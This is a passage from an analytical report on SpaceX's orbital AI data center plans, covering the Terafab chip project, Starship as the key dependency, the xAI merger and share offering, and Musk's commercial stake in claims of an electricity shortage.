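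The project's team has grown within months from a few dozen to about 300 people, including experienced recruits from TSMC and Intel. Gary Jiang, who ran chip plants for Intel, leads Tesla's side, and the SpaceX engineer John Federspiel coordinates the whole project. Some volume production seems plausible around 2030, but not in the third quarter of 2028.

### The chain from solar cells to customers

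Terafab is one of several connected plans. Solar cells power the satellites, Starship launches them, the chips inside them do the computing, and customers pay for it.

| Link | Company responsible | State in early December 2026 | Substitute if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells for satellites | SpaceX | Factory in Bastrop under construction in June | Cells from other makers, at a higher price |
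| AI satellites | SpaceX | Design and licence; first launch hoped for in 2027 | Data centers on the ground |
| Cheap launches | SpaceX | Starship still being proved | Falcon 9, for small numbers |
| Chips | Nvidia at first, later Terafab | Nvidia's orbital computer announced; Terafab at the foundations | Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung or Intel |
| Computing sold to customers | SpaceX | Large contracts for chips on the ground | None |

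The companies' plans depend most on Starship. If the solar cell factory is late, SpaceX can buy a few expensive cells and start with a smaller fleet. If Terafab is late, SpaceX can keep buying chips from Nvidia until it wants to launch tens of gigawatts a year. But if Starship doesn't become cheap to fly, AI satellites can't compete with data centers on the ground, and most of the cells and space chips will have no use. SpaceX calls Starship "the key enabler of our long-term growth strategy" in its prospectus. Its next generation of internet satellites also depends on Starship, so a long delay would hurt the business that earns most of the company's money.

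A chain like this is less likely to stay on schedule than any single link. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of being on time, and their delays were unrelated, the chance of all five being on time would be about 33 percent.

Tesla is essential to the orbital part of the chain only as a partner in Terafab. Its solar panels and batteries serve customers on the ground, and would become more valuable if the satellites failed and power stayed scarce. Musk's companies therefore have something to sell whether or not AI moves to orbit.

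SpaceX's computing business is also doing well without satellites. Its contracts with Anthropic and Google are for chips on the ground, and they help pay for the rest of the plan. If those customers left, SpaceX would have less money for satellites.

### One company instead of several

On 2 February 2026, eleven days after the Davos interview, SpaceX acquired xAI. The deal put the rockets, satellites and AI data centers in one company and gave xAI access to Starlink's profits. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, while its internet business earned $1.2 billion. SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI buildings and equipment that quarter, 76 percent of its capital spending.

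Starlink couldn't pay for all of this, so SpaceX sought money from the stock market. It published its prospectus on 20 May and in June offered 555.6 million shares at an expected price of $135, or $75 billion in total. Musk would keep about 82 percent of the votes, so shareholders who doubt the orbital plan couldn't outvote him.

In its prospectus, SpaceX makes the Davos argument with better figures. It says new data center capacity is "significantly outpacing electricity generation", and that American generation grew by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 while China's grew about twice as fast. It calls the Sun the only truly scalable answer to the energy limits of AI on Earth. SpaceX expected to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", but Musk has since moved the first launch to 2027.

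SpaceX's warnings to investors were much more cautious than Musk's speeches. In a confidential draft that Reuters saw in April, SpaceX wrote that orbital AI computing relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX also warned in the draft that space is harsh and unpredictable, Reuters reported. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasts this with Musk's remark at Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer".

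The law requires companies to list such risks, and the list is partly a defence against lawsuits, like Nvidia's warning about power, so the contrast, though real, doesn't show that SpaceX secretly expects to fail. The passages on Terafab are more informative because they describe actual agreements. SpaceX and Tesla had only a general framework, without financial terms or a schedule, and "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project", as quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). Electrek suspects that Musk rushed out the March announcement to help sell the shares. The timing supports that suspicion, but the hiring and construction since then suggest that Terafab was more than a sales pitch.

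Tesla and SpaceX haven't settled who will pay for which part of Terafab. A merger would make the question much less important, and Musk has cited Terafab and orbital data centers among his reasons for one. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion, according to *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026). Musk owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and controls SpaceX, so Tesla's other shareholders have reason to watch the exchange ratio. On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the two sides had made progress but had "not yet reached an agreement".

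### Musk's interest in a power shortage

The belief that electricity limits AI helps Musk sell almost everything his companies make for the AI industry. Tesla sells solar panels and batteries, and SpaceX sells launches and computing capacity that already has power. Some of these sales are between his own companies. According to Electrek, xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly Megapacks. Tesla also owns 19 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price.

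This is a good reason to check his figures, several of which were wrong in the direction that suited him. His figure for China's solar installations was more than three times the real one, which made solar power look even more capable of solving the problem. But his interest doesn't make the claim false. He also buys enormous amounts of power, and he has spent billions of dollars on turbines and batteries because the grid couldn't supply him in time. He was predicting the shortage in 2023, well before SpaceX had AI satellites to sell, though Tesla was already selling solar panels and batteries.

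Some of the companies that agree with Musk have interests of their own. Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips. Morgan Stanley, whose forecast of a 32 GW shortfall is the most detailed support for his view, also has an interest because it helped lead SpaceX's share offering, according to Fortune (2026). Banks are supposed to keep their analysts separate from such deals, and nothing suggests that this one affected the forecast.

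Musk's claim has better support from people who gain little if customers buy from him. Andy Jassy also sees a power shortage, and he runs Amazon, which competes with SpaceX in computing and satellites. Gillett and SemiAnalysis agree that the grid can't serve new data centers fast enough, and the shortfall in PJM's auction is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, Epoch AI, which doesn't sell solar panels or rockets either, expects only short delays.
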